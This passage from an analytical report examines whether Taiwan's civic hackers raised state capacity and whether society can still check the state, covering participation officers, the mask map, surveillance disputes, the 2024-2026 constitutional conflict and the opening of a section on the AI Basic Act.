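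| Presidential Hackathon | 2018 | Teams from agencies, charities and universities | Pick projects for the government to carry out | Support for a plan to manage the Touqian River |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) | August 2022 | The staff of a full ministry | Plan digital services for the whole government | A five-year plan for 2026–2030 |

### The participation officers

When Join opened in February 2015, the National Development Council assembled a new group of staff for each successful petition. Tang later discussed the drawbacks with one of the council's directors, Pang Guocai, in a conversation the government published. The people who could run a meeting, keep a public record or explain a policy in plain language worked in different units. Most could spare only part of their time, and those who had handled one petition rarely handled the next. Many petitions concerned several ministries,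 which had no regular way of working on them together. The council was also reorganising and could not set up a new team.

PDIS proposed spreading the work across the government. Premier Lin Chuan agreed in November 2016 and told each agency to appoint at least one participation officer. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) says that the government hired nobody new for this network of officers. PDIS looked for civil servants who already worked across departmental boundaries, and called itself the "servant of public servants". Lin, a co-author of the paper, co-founded PDIS, so this is partly an insider's account.

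According to PDIS's *What is Participation Officers*, most officers already worked in public relations, planning, evaluation or information technology. They meet every month and vote on which issues deserve a workshop. Ministries can propose their own problems alongside the public's petitions. A workshop lasts one day but takes one to three months to prepare, because the officer must interview the petitioner and other people with a stake in the issue, collect research and plan the discussion. Senior officials hear about the results every three months.

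The government had held 80 of these workshops by December 2020, or about 1.7 a month from the start of 2017, close to the intended two. From 2015 to 2020, 210 petitions gained the 5,000 signatures that oblige the government to reply. Even if each workshop had dealt with a different one of these petitions, at least 130 petitions would have received an ordinary reply without a workshop.

The network drew on people both inside and outside the civil service. PDIS modelled the new role on the liaison officers that ministries already had for dealing with parliament. A post on a popular internet forum had also called on civil servants to become "participation agents", and many had said they were willing. Outsiders supplied much of the method. Designers and open-source programmers trained the officers, and g0v members broadcast and transcribed the workshops.

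Some officials learned these methods well enough to teach them. According to an official trip report, *vTaiwan Open Consultation Training NYC 工作坊報告* (莊, 2018), Tang took PDIS staff and two participation officers, from the National Development Council and the Council of Agriculture, to New York in June 2018. Over two days, the group presented vTaiwan and Taiwan's open-government methods to American officials, academics and civic groups.

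### Redesigning the tax software

The officers' best-known case began when a designer complained on Join that Taiwan's tax-filing software was "explosively user-hostile". Almost everyone who paid income tax had to use it each May. It was full of jargon, it served Mac users badly, and people often found out halfway through that they needed more documents.

PDIS's *Citizens work together to create better tax filing software* dates the complaint to May 2016, but Berman and colleagues place it in the 2017 tax season. The later date is more likely because Tang did not join the cabinet until October 2016 and the new software was ready for the 2018 season.

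The finance ministry's participation officer took the complaint to a monthly meeting, and a series of workshops followed. Officials, users, designers and IT contractors listed the software's faults at the first workshop, looked for the planning mistakes that had caused them at the second, and worked on a new interface at the third, on 6 September. Berman and colleagues count four workshops, so there may have been another after PDIS published its account.

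The participants made their prototypes out of cut paper, which let people without programming skills rearrange a screen. Volunteers from design and engineering communities then turned the paper versions into interactive ones. The ministry passed the final design to the contractor that was rebuilding the system.

PDIS reports that officials were at first reluctant to give up control of the design. They later said that the workshops had added to their workload but helped them find out what users needed before the software was built. Participants complained that different people came to each workshop, so the group had to repeat earlier discussions, and that designers forgot to explain their jargon. They also said too few programmers attended, and some worried that parts of the design might be impossible to build. Others warned that officials and confident speakers could dominate the planning.

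After the launch, a survey by Trade-Van, an information services company, found that 77% of people who filed online finished within 20 minutes. Berman and colleagues say that filing used to take hours, but they give no earlier survey for comparison. The new software was probably much better, though the size of the improvement is unknown.

The case is good evidence that civic work raised state capacity, because it shows a skill passing from outsiders to officials. The ministry had offered online services for years without learning to test them on ordinary users. A designer pointed out the problem, volunteers showed officials how to fix it, and the staff responsible for the software said they would use the approach again. But they also said that if the cost was too high, they might replace the workshops with questionnaires, which can record complaints but don't let users redesign a screen.

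Officials also used the network for problems they had noticed themselves. In 2019, without a petition forcing it to act, the interior ministry asked the other officers to help with permits for hiking in the high mountains, because each authority had its own website and paperwork. PDIS's interns built and tested mock-ups, and the government hired contractors to connect the old systems and build a single site for applications.

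In 2017, officials learned more about the disposable tableware industry at a workshop prompted by a 16-year-old's petition, which she had written for a civics class assignment. Manufacturers explained that they had entered the business to protect people from hepatitis B, which was then common in Taiwan, and were now looking for new materials. From July 2019, Taiwan banned plastic straws for customers eating in at about 8,000 businesses and institutions, which removed an estimated 100 million straws a year. The workshop let the ban's opponents help plan it, though the environment agency might have introduced a ban anyway.

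### The mask map

Early in 2020, the government limited each person to two masks a week to prevent panic buying. People still needed to know which pharmacies had any. An entrepreneur who worked with g0v began the Face Mask Map, according to the March 2020 article that Smart Taiwan reposted. The government published a live feed of each mask seller's location and stock. Tang then joined programmers in an online chatroom, where they quickly produced a range of maps and apps.

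The first version crashed within hours under hundreds of thousands of queries. The government responded by providing enough computing power and bandwidth for the whole population to use it. A map was online within three days, according to 邱's *從口罩地圖到「光復超人」！公民科技成災防新力量、7月釋出首波數位元件*, an April 2026 newspaper report that draws on an official at moda.

Each side contributed something the other lacked. The volunteers could build and improve many apps faster than a ministry could commission one, but they could not count the masks in every pharmacy, and the first version they built could not handle the demand. The government had the stock records and the money for servers.

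In 2012, the interior ministry obstructed the engineers who copied its property data. Eight years later, the government published live data for outsiders to use and strengthened the service when those outsiders drew more visitors than it could handle. This lesson is easier to trace than most because Tang personally brought it from g0v into the government.

The article also says that the maps reduced panic and helped prevent a black market. It gives no measurements to support either claim, and rationing alone could have had the same effects. It also doesn't report how often the maps were wrong. Stock data can mislead people if a pharmacy records its sales late or sells out while a customer is on the way. One of the article's two authors, Glen Weyl, was not a detached observer, since he later wrote *Plurality* with Tang.

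The government has not made this kind of openness routine. 邱 reports that in April 2026, 莊盈志, head of moda's international department, admitted that rules still prevented agencies from releasing some data of public value. In 2020, an emergency and a minister who knew the programmers helped overcome such obstacles.

### LASS moves from protest to partnership

LASS (Location Aware Sensing System) is a volunteer network that has monitored the environment since 2015. Official air-quality stations were too few, and reported too seldom, to fully inform people about the air where they lived. So LASS helped with AirBox, Academia Sinica's project to measure PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. LASS members designed an open-source sensor that people could assemble themselves, and built a system to upload and display the readings. Within a few months, residents across Taiwan could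 check pollution levels in real time.

LASS began as a protest against official inaction. Its members preferred to press the government from outside and often clashed with the Environmental Protection Agency. As the network grew and attracted attention from companies and researchers, it started lobbying agencies to use small sensors themselves. It also worked with the government to set up monitoring stations in Taipei's primary schools.

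LASS formed its closest partnership with the Water Resources Agency. According to Liu and Chiang, volunteers went through the agency's datasets, apps and online systems, found what was missing and persuaded officials to release more. After a meeting with another volunteer group, the agency updated its river records with identification codes from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. The codes let researchers link Taiwan's rivers to international data.

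The volunteers then chose the Touqian River in Hsinchu to try shared river management. A river basin falls under several agencies, each with its own records, such as those on water, sewers, land and population. Members entered the project in the Presidential Hackathon to gain publicity and official support. Liu and Chiang say that other river basins later copied the arrangement, and that LASS has worked with at least five agencies and more than 20 civic groups.

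LASS members told Liu and Chiang how they won officials over. They started with data an agency already held, because new projects had to go through tendering, which was slow and made groups compete for money. They chose tasks with quick results, such as converting files to a usable format. They praised officials' contributions in public and found encouragement more effective than criticism.

Some LASS members now advise agencies without pay. They guide contractors and help write specifications, which describe what a contractor must build. A poor specification can leave a ministry with a system that it cannot maintain or move its data out of, so this advice meets a serious need. But if officials still cannot write a good specification without LASS, the volunteers are substituting for state capacity instead of raising it.

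The evidence is mixed. Liu and Chiang write that LASS saved the government a lot of staff time and money, as one would expect from substitution. They also found that officials understood the uses of their data better, a gain that could last. Their account relies heavily on interviews with LASS members. LASS also worked most closely with a different agency from the one it had mainly fought, which complicates the story of conflict turning into partnership.

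### Whether the state was already capable

Taiwan's government may have needed little help from civic hackers because it was already strong. *After Hegemony* (2020), a chapter on the legacy of one-party rule, argues that Taiwan entered its democratic era with a highly capable central government, largely independent of social pressure. Civil society was lively but fragmented, with shallow roots. On this account, the KMT regime built the state's capacity decades before g0v existed.

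Liu and Chiang trace the government's own work on digital services to the 1980s. In the 1990s, the government built a network that connected its agencies, and in 1998 it launched a national e-government programme. Over the next decade, the programme put services online and replaced many paper documents with electronic ones. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Smart Government Digital Development and Enhancement Plan (2026–2030)* (2026) opens with a history that presents the plan as a continuation of that programme and does not mention g0v.

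Taiwan also learned from other governments. GovInsider's *GovMesh Digest* describes T-Road, a secure system for exchanging official data, which Taiwan modelled on Estonia's X-Road. The finance ministry had its own reasons to simplify taxes, because since 2008 the government had been using the World Bank's rankings to review the rules for businesses.

This explains a good deal, since a weak state could not have tracked masks pharmacy by pharmacy, and the participation officers would have achieved little in ministries that could not carry out decisions. But a state that collects taxes well can still design bad tax software. By 2012, Taiwan had been running its e-government programme for 14 years and still could not keep a property website working. In 2017, people were still struggling to file their taxes online.

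The civic hackers and designers therefore made a fairly specific contribution. They taught officials to test a service on the people who use it, publish data in a form others can build on, and hold a recorded discussion with critics before making a decision. Taiwan passes the first test for these skills, but not for the government's digital capacity as a whole, much of which came from older programmes, contractors and foreign examples.

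Comparing agencies would make this verdict more reliable. Researchers could pick an agency that resembled the Water Resources Agency in 2015 but never worked with LASS, and count how many usable datasets each had published by 2024.

Poppeck (2026), in *Technological Innovation in the Public Sector*, does not attempt such a comparison. His monograph asks what Germany can learn from Taiwan's "GovTech", the companies, agencies and other groups that develop technology for government. Part of it concerns the gap between a promising prototype and lasting use, commonly called the "valley of death". The study was a master's project based on documents and nine expert interviews. Nine experts can explain how agencies, companies, universities and civic hackers work together, but they cannot reliably say how much each group contributed.

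### The claim about trust in government

Tang and other admirers of Taiwan often say that trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020, or to 91% in some versions. The numbers appear to come from polls that asked about different people. The 9% matches President Ma's approval rating, which fell to 9.2% in a television channel's poll in September 2013. In spring 2020, some polls put President Tsai Ing-wen's approval at about 70%, and the health minister who led the pandemic response scored around 90%.

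Presidential approval differs from trust in government, because a voter may dislike a president's policies and still trust the civil service and the courts. Comparing the approval ratings of a very unpopular president and a health minister during an emergency is even weaker evidence of how trust changed.

The timing also makes digital participation an unlikely cause of the large rise. In late 2018, Tsai's approval fell below 30% and her party lost the local elections badly. By then, Tang had been in the cabinet for two years and the participation officers were holding regular workshops. The rise came after Tsai's re-election campaign, the protests in Hong Kong and the successful early response to COVID-19.

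Few people took part directly. Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS*, a Korean account of vTaiwan, puts participation in the online stage of the Uber consultation at about 900 people. Even the highest published count, more than 4,500, is tiny in a country with more than 19 million eligible voters. Digital participation could still have improved public opinion indirectly, because millions of people used the tax software and the mask maps. To measure that effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same question about trust before and after each service appeared, and compare its users with similar non-users.

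### Co-optation

Taiwan's government gained skills partly by taking in people from g0v, most obviously Tang. Pressian treats her appointment as a sign that civil society had moved from criticising policy to helping design it. Tang linked the volunteers' methods to Join, where civil servants could use them without the volunteers.

Working with the state can change critics even if they never join the government. LASS's members learned to praise officials and choose tasks that agencies would find easy. This was sensible, because it got agencies to release data that protest had not. But a group that depends on an agency's goodwill may hesitate to publish readings that embarrass that agency. An investigator could check whether LASS members still publicly dispute official air-quality figures as often as they did in 2015.

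In 2022 the European Democracy Hub saw no sign of co-optation, but it thought the line between civic and government technology had begun to blur. Its main example of continued independence was the website for reporting illegal factories, which had received more than 4,200 reports by June that year despite the factory owners' powerful lobby. This shows that volunteers could still organise around an issue that was awkward for the government. The number of reports does not show how many factories the government closed.

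Volunteers have remained active in emergencies. In 2015, after a dust explosion at a water park injured hundreds of people, the official system for finding patients broke down, and g0v built a replacement within 48 hours. Ten years later, after a typhoon struck Hualien, local groups created the platform 光復超人 ("Guangfu Superman") to collect information about the damage. Groups like these would have been less likely to appear if the government had absorbed the civic hackers.

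These cases reflect less well on the state, which still needed volunteers to organise information in a disaster a decade after the explosion. moda has responded by planning a formal system of cooperation, in which the government would control the rules and resources but leave room for civic groups to take part.

According to 邱, in *理解公民科技4》3大瓶頸卡關 制度挑戰一次看*, one of moda's stated aims is for civic groups to fill gaps in the government's work more precisely, without competing or clashing with it. That would be useful after a typhoon, when two conflicting maps could lead to deaths. Applied more widely, it would discourage civic groups from competing with the government, the practice that made g0v valuable. The property map and Budget Maps both did this, and officials learned from them partly because the projects embarrassed them.

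The state shows little sign so far of having absorbed the civic hackers, but some of them now have more reason to avoid quarrelling with it. They could have still more reason under moda's plans if access to data or emergency work comes to depend on being a good partner.

### What survived Tang's departure

The fourth test is whether the arrangement lasts, and moda's record is somewhat encouraging. Under Tang's successors, the ministry still works with civic groups, and officials present their projects as a success. Recent examples include simpler applications for public childcare, a booking system for young children who need early treatment, and digital tools for controlling dengue fever. After a typhoon in 2025, a map of asbestos roofs helped the government plan how to remove dangerous waste.

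moda has also set dates for new work. It planned to publish 12 reusable software components for disasters in two batches, in July and December 2026, and rules for cooperation between agencies and civic groups in October. It aimed to finish testing both by June 2027. The ministry also wants a list of skilled volunteers whom it can call on quickly. These plans are evidence that support for civic technology did not end with Tang.

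moda's own description of the problem is less encouraging. In April 2026, it said that agencies and civic groups mostly worked separately and had no stable way to exchange information. Skilled people were scattered, and each project tended to start without the benefit of earlier ones. 莊盈志 said that many young people who had worked with the ministry had since gone abroad or changed fields. That is nearly ten years after the government approved the participation officers, who were meant to provide a regular connection between ministries and the public.

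The officers have some protection because a cabinet directive requires agencies to appoint them, whether or not the digital minister is sympathetic. However, a ministry can give the title to someone with no time for the work, and PDIS used to provide much of the training and help choose the cases. Berman and colleagues published their study in July 2025, but their count of workshops ends in 2020 and their three cases date from 2017 to 2019. The network's best-documented achievements therefore all come from Tang's time as minister without portfolio.

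The government's priorities have shifted as well. President Lai's digital policy promises more public participation, but the 2026–2030 plan concentrates on convenient services, administrative efficiency and help for people with poor access to technology. It relies heavily on AI to achieve these goals. Citizens may get better services without helping to design them.

Taiwan has passed only part of the fourth test. A ministry, a legal duty to appoint participation officers and some joint projects have survived the departure of the person most closely associated with them. It is much less clear that the habit of redesigning policies with critics has survived. No party other than the DPP has yet had to decide whether to keep the participation officers or moda.

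## Whether society can still stop the state

Most of the cooperation described so far made the government better at its job. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also requires that people be able to stop a capable state from doing something it badly wants to do. The mask map is not evidence that they can, because ministers wanted it as much as the volunteers did.

The third test is whether society can check the state, which is a separate ability from helping it. A group may be very useful to a ministry yet unable to refuse it anything, and one that has never helped an official may still block a policy. In four disputes over technology that came to a head between 2020 and 2022, while Tang was in the cabinet, organised groups opposed a government plan.

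### The chip-based identity card

In mid-2020, Taiwan's interior ministry planned to start replacing identity cards that October with electronic ones containing a chip. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, the Judicial Reform Foundation and some academics objected. They feared that a leak from a central database could expose everyone's details, and doubted that the ministry understood cybersecurity. The ministry had not fully explained what the card would hold and refused to change the law before introducing the card.

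In June 2020 Wei (Azim) Hung, writing in the magazine New Bloom, urged people to take the dispute to vTaiwan and vote on Polis, as they had over Uber. He also reported that formal dialogue between the government and the public had not begun. A vTaiwan discussion could have found compromises, such as making the chip optional, but vTaiwan's volunteers could not make the interior ministry attend or delay its timetable.

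The cabinet suspended the card in January 2021 and said it would prepare a dedicated law first, which met one of the objectors' main demands. They had pressed for it through public statements, the press and sympathetic legislators, and there is no sign that the vTaiwan discussion decided the matter. The cabinet did not cancel the card, however, so a later government could pass the law and bring it back.

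### The health insurance database

Nearly everyone in Taiwan belongs to a single public health insurance scheme, and the government wanted to keep supplying its records to medical researchers without asking patients. In 2012, according to the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case* (2022), the association and two other groups sent the insurance administration letters from people who wanted their records left out. The administration refused, and the campaigners went to court.

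They lost in the ordinary courts, and seven of them petitioned the Constitutional Court in December 2017. While they waited, the Open Culture Foundation, which backs g0v, publicly joined the rights groups. Its director, Lee Hsin-ying, told the Taipei Times in July 2022 that "only authoritarian nations would allow access to personal information without a person's consent". Her remark is direct evidence against co-optation, because an organisation close to the civic hackers was criticising a government in which the best-known civic hacker was a minister.

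The Constitutional Court ruled on 12 August 2022 that the data protection law could allow research on medical records that no longer identified the patient, according to its official summary (憲法法庭, 2022). But it found it unconstitutional that the health insurance law did not specify who could use the database, for what purpose or under what supervision, and that patients had no way to opt out. The government had three years to change the law.

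The court was more cautious about supervision. It found that Taiwan had no independent body to protect personal data and that this risked being unconstitutional. Justice 黃 (2022) pointed out in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* that this finding was only a warning. In the same partial dissent, which four other justices joined, he complained that on the central question the majority had asked for little more than a proper legal basis for what the government was already doing. The campaigners welcomed the right to opt out but regretted that the data protection law had survived.

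The state complied late and in part. The insurance administration began taking opt-out applications on 12 August 2025, the day the deadline expired, according to the Taipei Times. That December, parliament passed a law on managing the data, which lets people withhold all or some of their records from research but treats anyone who does nothing as having agreed. The campaigners had wanted researchers to ask for consent first. Most people are unlikely ever to fill in the opt-out form.

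The independent authority is further behind. Parliament voted in May 2023 to create a data protection commission, and a preparatory office has since been drafting its rules. 鍾 (2026), in *公私機關超過百筆個資外洩事故 72小時內須通報*, described four sets of them, including a duty to report any leak of more than 100 people's data within 72 hours. But in mid-November 2026, 15 months after the court's deadline, the commission still did not exist because parliament had not passed the act to set it up. The cabinet had budgeted NT$177 million for preparations in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *個資外洩頻傳...個資會明年籌備預算編1.7億 張惇涵籲立院速審組織法*. A KMT legislator criticised the cabinet for the delay, and the cabinet's secretary-general asked parliament, where the KMT and its ally have a majority, to speed up its review of the act.

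Until the commission opens, each ministry supervises data protection in its own field. This arrangement looked weak that autumn, when hackers took 690,000 records from a travel company and about 100,000 from the foreign ministry's consular bureau, according to one legislator's count in 蕃新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). The foreign ministry has a conflict of interest in judging a leak from its own bureau.

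### Phone tracking during the pandemic

In January 2020 the government began using mobile phone signals to check that people in quarantine stayed at home, a system it called an electronic fence. In May 2021 it added a contact-tracing service. A visitor to a shop or restaurant scanned a code and sent a free text message to the number 1922. The phone companies stored the visitor's phone number, the time and a code for the place, and health officials could ask for the record if somebody caught COVID-19. The companies were supposed to delete each record after 28 days.

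Plurality describes Taiwan's contact tracing as anonymous and decentralised. "Decentralised" is fair, since no ministry held all the messages, but "anonymous" is hard to accept for the 1922 system because everyone in Taiwan has to register their SIM card under their own name.

In June 2021 a judge revealed that police had used 1922 messages in a criminal investigation. The epidemic command centre replied that the messages were for disease prevention only. The design had made this misuse possible, since police could trace a person with the same information health officials used.

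In *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?*, Lee and Kuo (2024) asked whether tools like these amounted to democracy or surveillance. They proposed telling the two apart by whether the law restrains the state's use of private data and whether civic groups help build the systems. The pandemic made interviews hard to arrange, so they relied on government papers, laws, newspapers and earlier research.

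Their legal arguments drew on a 2022 investigation by the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog. It found that the command centre had introduced electronic tracking hastily, before issuing proper guidance, and could have violated the rights of the people it monitored. The investigators also found that the centre had relied too heavily on broadly worded clauses in the disease control law, and that emergency measures had begun to become normal practice.

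Lee and Kuo are more positive about participation. They think the public accepted the tracking partly because civic engineers had worked with the government for years. They cite a 2020 survey in which 68.2% of respondents put public safety above individual privacy or freedom, and 21.4% took the opposite view. They contrast this with Britain, where fear of a "surveillance society" helped defeat a national identity card.

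Lee and Kuo conclude that people will keep disputing what digital democracy means, and that its practice in Taiwan has unintentionally invited surveillance by companies as well as the state. By early 2021, for example, the government had authorised 13 commercial banks to connect to a platform through which citizens can share their official records. Lee and Kuo doubt that people who agree to be tracked in an epidemic are also agreeing to commercial use of their data.

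The documents support the legal criticism well, but the explanation of public attitudes is weaker. The survey asked about a general choice between values before the 1922 system existed, and the comparison with Britain overlooks Taiwan's own revolt against a chip-based identity card. Documents also cannot show how often police used the messages, which matters most for deciding whether the misuse was an isolated lapse or a regular practice.

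The critics in this dispute did not stop the tracking, though a judge and the press obtained a public promise from the state. The Control Yuan reported after the tracking had run for about two years. The special pandemic law expired in June 2023. A year later, parliament let investigators track suspects by satellite positioning and identify nearby phones using vehicles that imitate phone masts. It did not include the ban rights groups had requested on using these vehicles around protests. The groups had more success with a 2020 draft, which would have let investigators plant malware to read encrypted messages. They campaigned against that power, and the government left it out of the 2024 version.

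### A draft law on online platforms

At the end of June 2022, the National Communications Commission (NCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, published a draft Digital Intermediary Services Act. The draft borrowed from the European Union's law on online platforms and would have placed extra duties on the largest platforms. Government agencies could have asked a court to restrict illegal content and, while the court decided, required platforms to attach a warning to posts the agencies considered false.

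The warnings caused most of the anger. Opposition politicians, platform companies, legal scholars and users of Taiwan's big discussion forums said the government would label its critics' posts before a judge had reviewed them. Few people defended the draft in public, though the commission's supporters could argue that a court would have the final word and that Taiwan faces a great deal of false information from China. The commission called off its last hearing in August and took the draft back to rewrite it.

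This defeat was the quickest of the four, taking less than three months. Local elections were due that November, so the governing party had a reason to avoid a long argument about censorship. In early 2023, the defence ministry also backed down, withdrawing a bill within weeks. The bill would have obliged the media and online platforms to cooperate with the government during mobilisation for war.

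Stopping the platform bill was a limited victory for the public, because Taiwan already had a less visible system for blocking websites, and it carried on. The bill would have given courts a role, but the existing system mostly bypassed them. It works by stopping internet providers from looking up a site's address. In the year to May 2024, providers blocked 29 domains under court orders and 36,559 after emergency requests from law enforcement, mainly to fight fraud. In April 2024 the system apparently cut off every site hosted by WordPress for seven hours.

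### Which instruments did the constraining

| Dispute | What moved the government | Part played by civic technologists | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity card | Campaigning, expert criticism and the press | Explaining the security risks, and a vTaiwan discussion | The option of trying again with a new law |
| Health database | Ten years of letters and lawsuits | The Open Culture Foundation campaigned with rights groups | The database, with consent assumed |
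| Phone tracking | A judge's disclosure, the press and the Control Yuan | Some had helped to build pandemic tools | The tracking, until the emergency passed |
| Platform law | Public anger before an election | Forum users and platform operators objected | Its existing system for blocking websites |

Objectors stopped the state almost entirely through courts, elections, the press and public campaigns. No ministry gave way because of a forked website or a consensus score. Everything the objectors relied on existed in Taiwan before g0v.

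Technical knowledge still mattered, because a campaign against a chip card needs people who can explain how a central database fails. A court can consider that argument only if someone outside the government can make it. In these disputes, older institutions had the power to act on the experts' arguments.

The groups that stopped the government were also mostly not the ones that had helped it. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, for example, did not build mask maps or advise water engineers. Some groups in Taiwan seem to cooperate with the government while others sue it. This division of labour protects society as a whole against co-optation, because a ministry that wins over the programmers can still be sued by other groups. It is less clear how hard the government's partners would oppose it themselves. The Open Culture Foundation is the best evidence that at least one organisation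 can both cooperate with the government and challenge it.

### The constitutional conflict since 2024

Some of the institutions that constrained the government in those years are now much weaker. In the January 2024 elections, the DPP kept the presidency but lost control of parliament, where the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) formed a majority. The two sides have since used their constitutional powers to disable each other.

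| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Seven of the Constitutional Court's 15 justices retire |
| December 2024 | Parliament rejects President Lai's nominees and requires at least 10 justices for a ruling |
| January 2025 | Parliament cuts about NT$207.5 billion from the central government's budget |
| July and August 2025 | Voters reject the recall of all 31 KMT legislators who face a vote, and parliament rejects a second list of justices |
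| December 2025 | Premier Cho refuses to countersign a law, and five justices strike down the rule requiring 10 |
| May 2026 | The opposition brings an impeachment motion against Lai to a vote, with 62 seats when it needs 76 |
| September 2026 | Parliament rejects all 27 nominees to the Control Yuan |

The court's difficulties matter most for the third test. Five of its eight remaining justices issue rulings, while the other three refuse to take part because they believe that eight are too few, according to Focus Taiwan's *The Legislature's motion to impeach President Lai Ching-te*. The KMT and the TPP denounced the December 2025 ruling, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker, Presidential Office chief clash over grand justice vacancies* (2026). If campaigners brought a case like the health insurance one today, the five might decide in their favour, but parliament could deny that the judgment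 was valid.

The opposition has a serious argument. Voters gave it a majority, and the constitution lets parliament reject nominees. The premier's countersignature had always been a formality. Cho first withheld it from a law that gave local governments, most of them then run by the KMT, a larger share of tax revenue. Focus Taiwan's *Premier Cho declines to countersign 3 legal revisions* (2026) lists four more laws he blocked in February and March 2026. An executive that can ignore any law it considers unconstitutional escapes one of the main checks on its power. An American scholar called the practice "blatantly unconstitutional", according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier defends use of countersignature as U.S. scholar raises concerns* (2026).

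The government replies that parliament caused the problem by crippling the court that would normally settle such disputes. Cho called his refusal the executive's "final means" of correcting an unlawful act, and pointed out that parliament could remove him with a vote of no confidence. The opposition has been reluctant to use that power because the president could then dissolve parliament and call an election.

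Both camps claimed to speak for society in the 2025 recall votes. Civic groups, supported by the DPP, collected the signatures and presented the campaign as citizens disciplining legislators who had damaged the constitution and the country's defences. The KMT called it an attempt by the governing party to overturn an election it had lost. Voters kept every legislator who faced recall, which strengthens the KMT's case, although a recall also needs yes votes from a quarter of the electorate and would have been hard to win in safe seats.

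Parliament also used its budget power over the digital agencies. The January 2025 cuts affected moda and most other ministries. For 2026, parliament froze 30% of the NCC's budget until the commission had reported on its work, and a committee accepted those reports only in November. In July, four of the NCC's seven seats were empty and the other three members' terms were about to end, according to CNA's *政院再提NCC委員名單 7人專長橫跨電信傳播法律領域* (2026). Parliament can legitimately use the budget to check a regulator that once tried to label online posts, but a regulator without members cannot protect anybody. Not all digital spending is falling, as the cabinet has proposed raising the 2027 budget of moda's digital industries agency by roughly NT$1.2 billion, to about NT$6.5 billion.

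The Control Yuan is in a similar position. The members who criticised phone tracking began six-year terms in August 2020, and legislators rejected all 27 nominees to succeed them (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees*, 2026). Members of the National Human Rights Commission also sit in the Control Yuan. The commission's vice-chair, Chi Hui-jung, had warned in June that it might not survive, and asked for a law to make it fully independent.

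The opposition majority has legislated as well as obstructed. In February 2026 the KMT caucus listed the health data law and stronger data protection rules among its achievements. But the data protection rules still have no independent body to enforce them.

The local elections of 28 November 2026 did not settle the conflict. The KMT won 11 of the 22 cities and counties and kept Taipei, while the DPP rose from five to ten, its best result in a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026). The results did not change the majority in parliament or fill the court's vacancies. The first scheduled chance to change the balance is the presidential election in January 2028, according to ABC Color's *El opositor KMT retiene alcaldías de Taipéi y Nuevo Taipéi* (2026).

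### What the digital tools did in the conflict

Taiwan's consultation tools were of little use in this conflict. Join's rules exclude petitions about the powers of the president and parliament, which the two sides were fighting over. vTaiwan needs a minister who can bring the right officials into the discussion, but the ministers were parties to the dispute. The participation officers work for the cabinet, so the opposition had no reason to treat them as neutral.

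Other technology was useful to people who had already taken sides. Social media helped both camps find supporters and spread their arguments, and anyone could follow bills and debates on parliament's website. Recall campaigners could organise online, but they still had to collect signatures on paper.

Admirers of Taiwan often present its digital tools as a remedy for polarisation, although nobody designed Polis to settle a struggle for power and it would be unfair to blame it for failing to do so. In September 2026, speakers at a seminar in Taipei said that the way out of the deadlock was dialogue between the parties, not a constitutional amendment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Amending constitution won't solve Taiwan's political deadlock* (2026). After a decade of experience with software for finding common ground, Taiwan's party leaders showed no sign of wanting to use it with each other.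 A statement that both camps support is of little help if each expects to gain more by holding out.

The conflict also exposes a gap in the narrow corridor theory, which treats the state as one actor and society as another. Here two elected parts of the state are constraining each other, and each has millions of voters behind it. More constraint of this kind does not necessarily protect citizens better, since it has disabled a court and a watchdog they used to turn to.

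### What the international scores add

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, gave Taiwan 79 points out of 100 for internet freedom in the year to May 2024.

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 24 of 25 |
| Limits on content | 29 of 35 |
| Violations of users' rights | 26 of 40 |

Taiwan's total score is among the best in Asia. As the four disputes would suggest, it is weaker on state surveillance and on companies' collection of personal data, where it received only half the available points for each.

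The scores do not show who deserves the credit. High marks for free speech could reflect civic groups' victories or a government that rarely tried to censor anyone. The third category also deducts points for cyberattacks, many of which come from China, so part of Taiwan's loss does not reflect its own government's behavior. The period the scores cover also ended just as the constitutional conflict was beginning.

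In 2026, International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that assesses democracies, lowered Taiwan's mark for judicial independence, and the opposition used this to attack the government. A DPP official, quoted in 三立新聞網's *國際報告稱台灣司法開倒車 黃子一列4原因*, blamed parliament for rejecting the nominees and raising the court's quorum. The lower mark confirms that something has gone wrong with the courts, but it doesn't show which camp is responsible.

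### The verdict on the third test

Taiwan passes the third test on the evidence up to 2022. The government failed to get the chip card and platform law it wanted, and it had to let patients withdraw from a database it had controlled for two decades. Working with civic hackers had not silenced its opponents. Taiwan did worse on phone tracking, because an emergency and broad public support let the state act before it had to answer questions.

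Taiwan passes this test mainly because it is a democracy, and only in small part because of its digital democracy. The pass is also less secure than it was. Protest, the press and elections still work, as voters showed in 2025 and 2026. But the slower checks, which can force a government to obey a rule when the public has lost interest, now depend on five justices whose authority parliament disputes, a Control Yuan without new members and a data protection commission that has yet to open.

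## How Taiwan governs AI and consults the public about it

Taiwan's parliament and cabinet produced a law on AI despite their conflict. Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), and the act took effect on 14 January 2026. A basic act sets principles and gives the government tasks. Ministries must then write the detailed rules or ask parliament for further laws.

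### What the Act requires

The Act has 20 articles. It requires the government to promote AI in line with seven principles, listed on moda's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* page. In short, they are sustainability, human autonomy, privacy, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. Human autonomy includes allowing people to oversee AI systems, and transparency includes disclosing or labelling what the systems produce.

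The Act divides the work among four levels of government.

| Body | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| A special committee chaired by the premier | Coordinates and supervises AI policy and adopts national guidelines |
| National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) | Has overall charge of the Act, drafts the guidelines and staffs the committee |
| moda | Writes a framework for classifying risks and provides tools for testing AI |
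| Other ministries | Decide which uses in their own fields are high-risk, and write rules for them |

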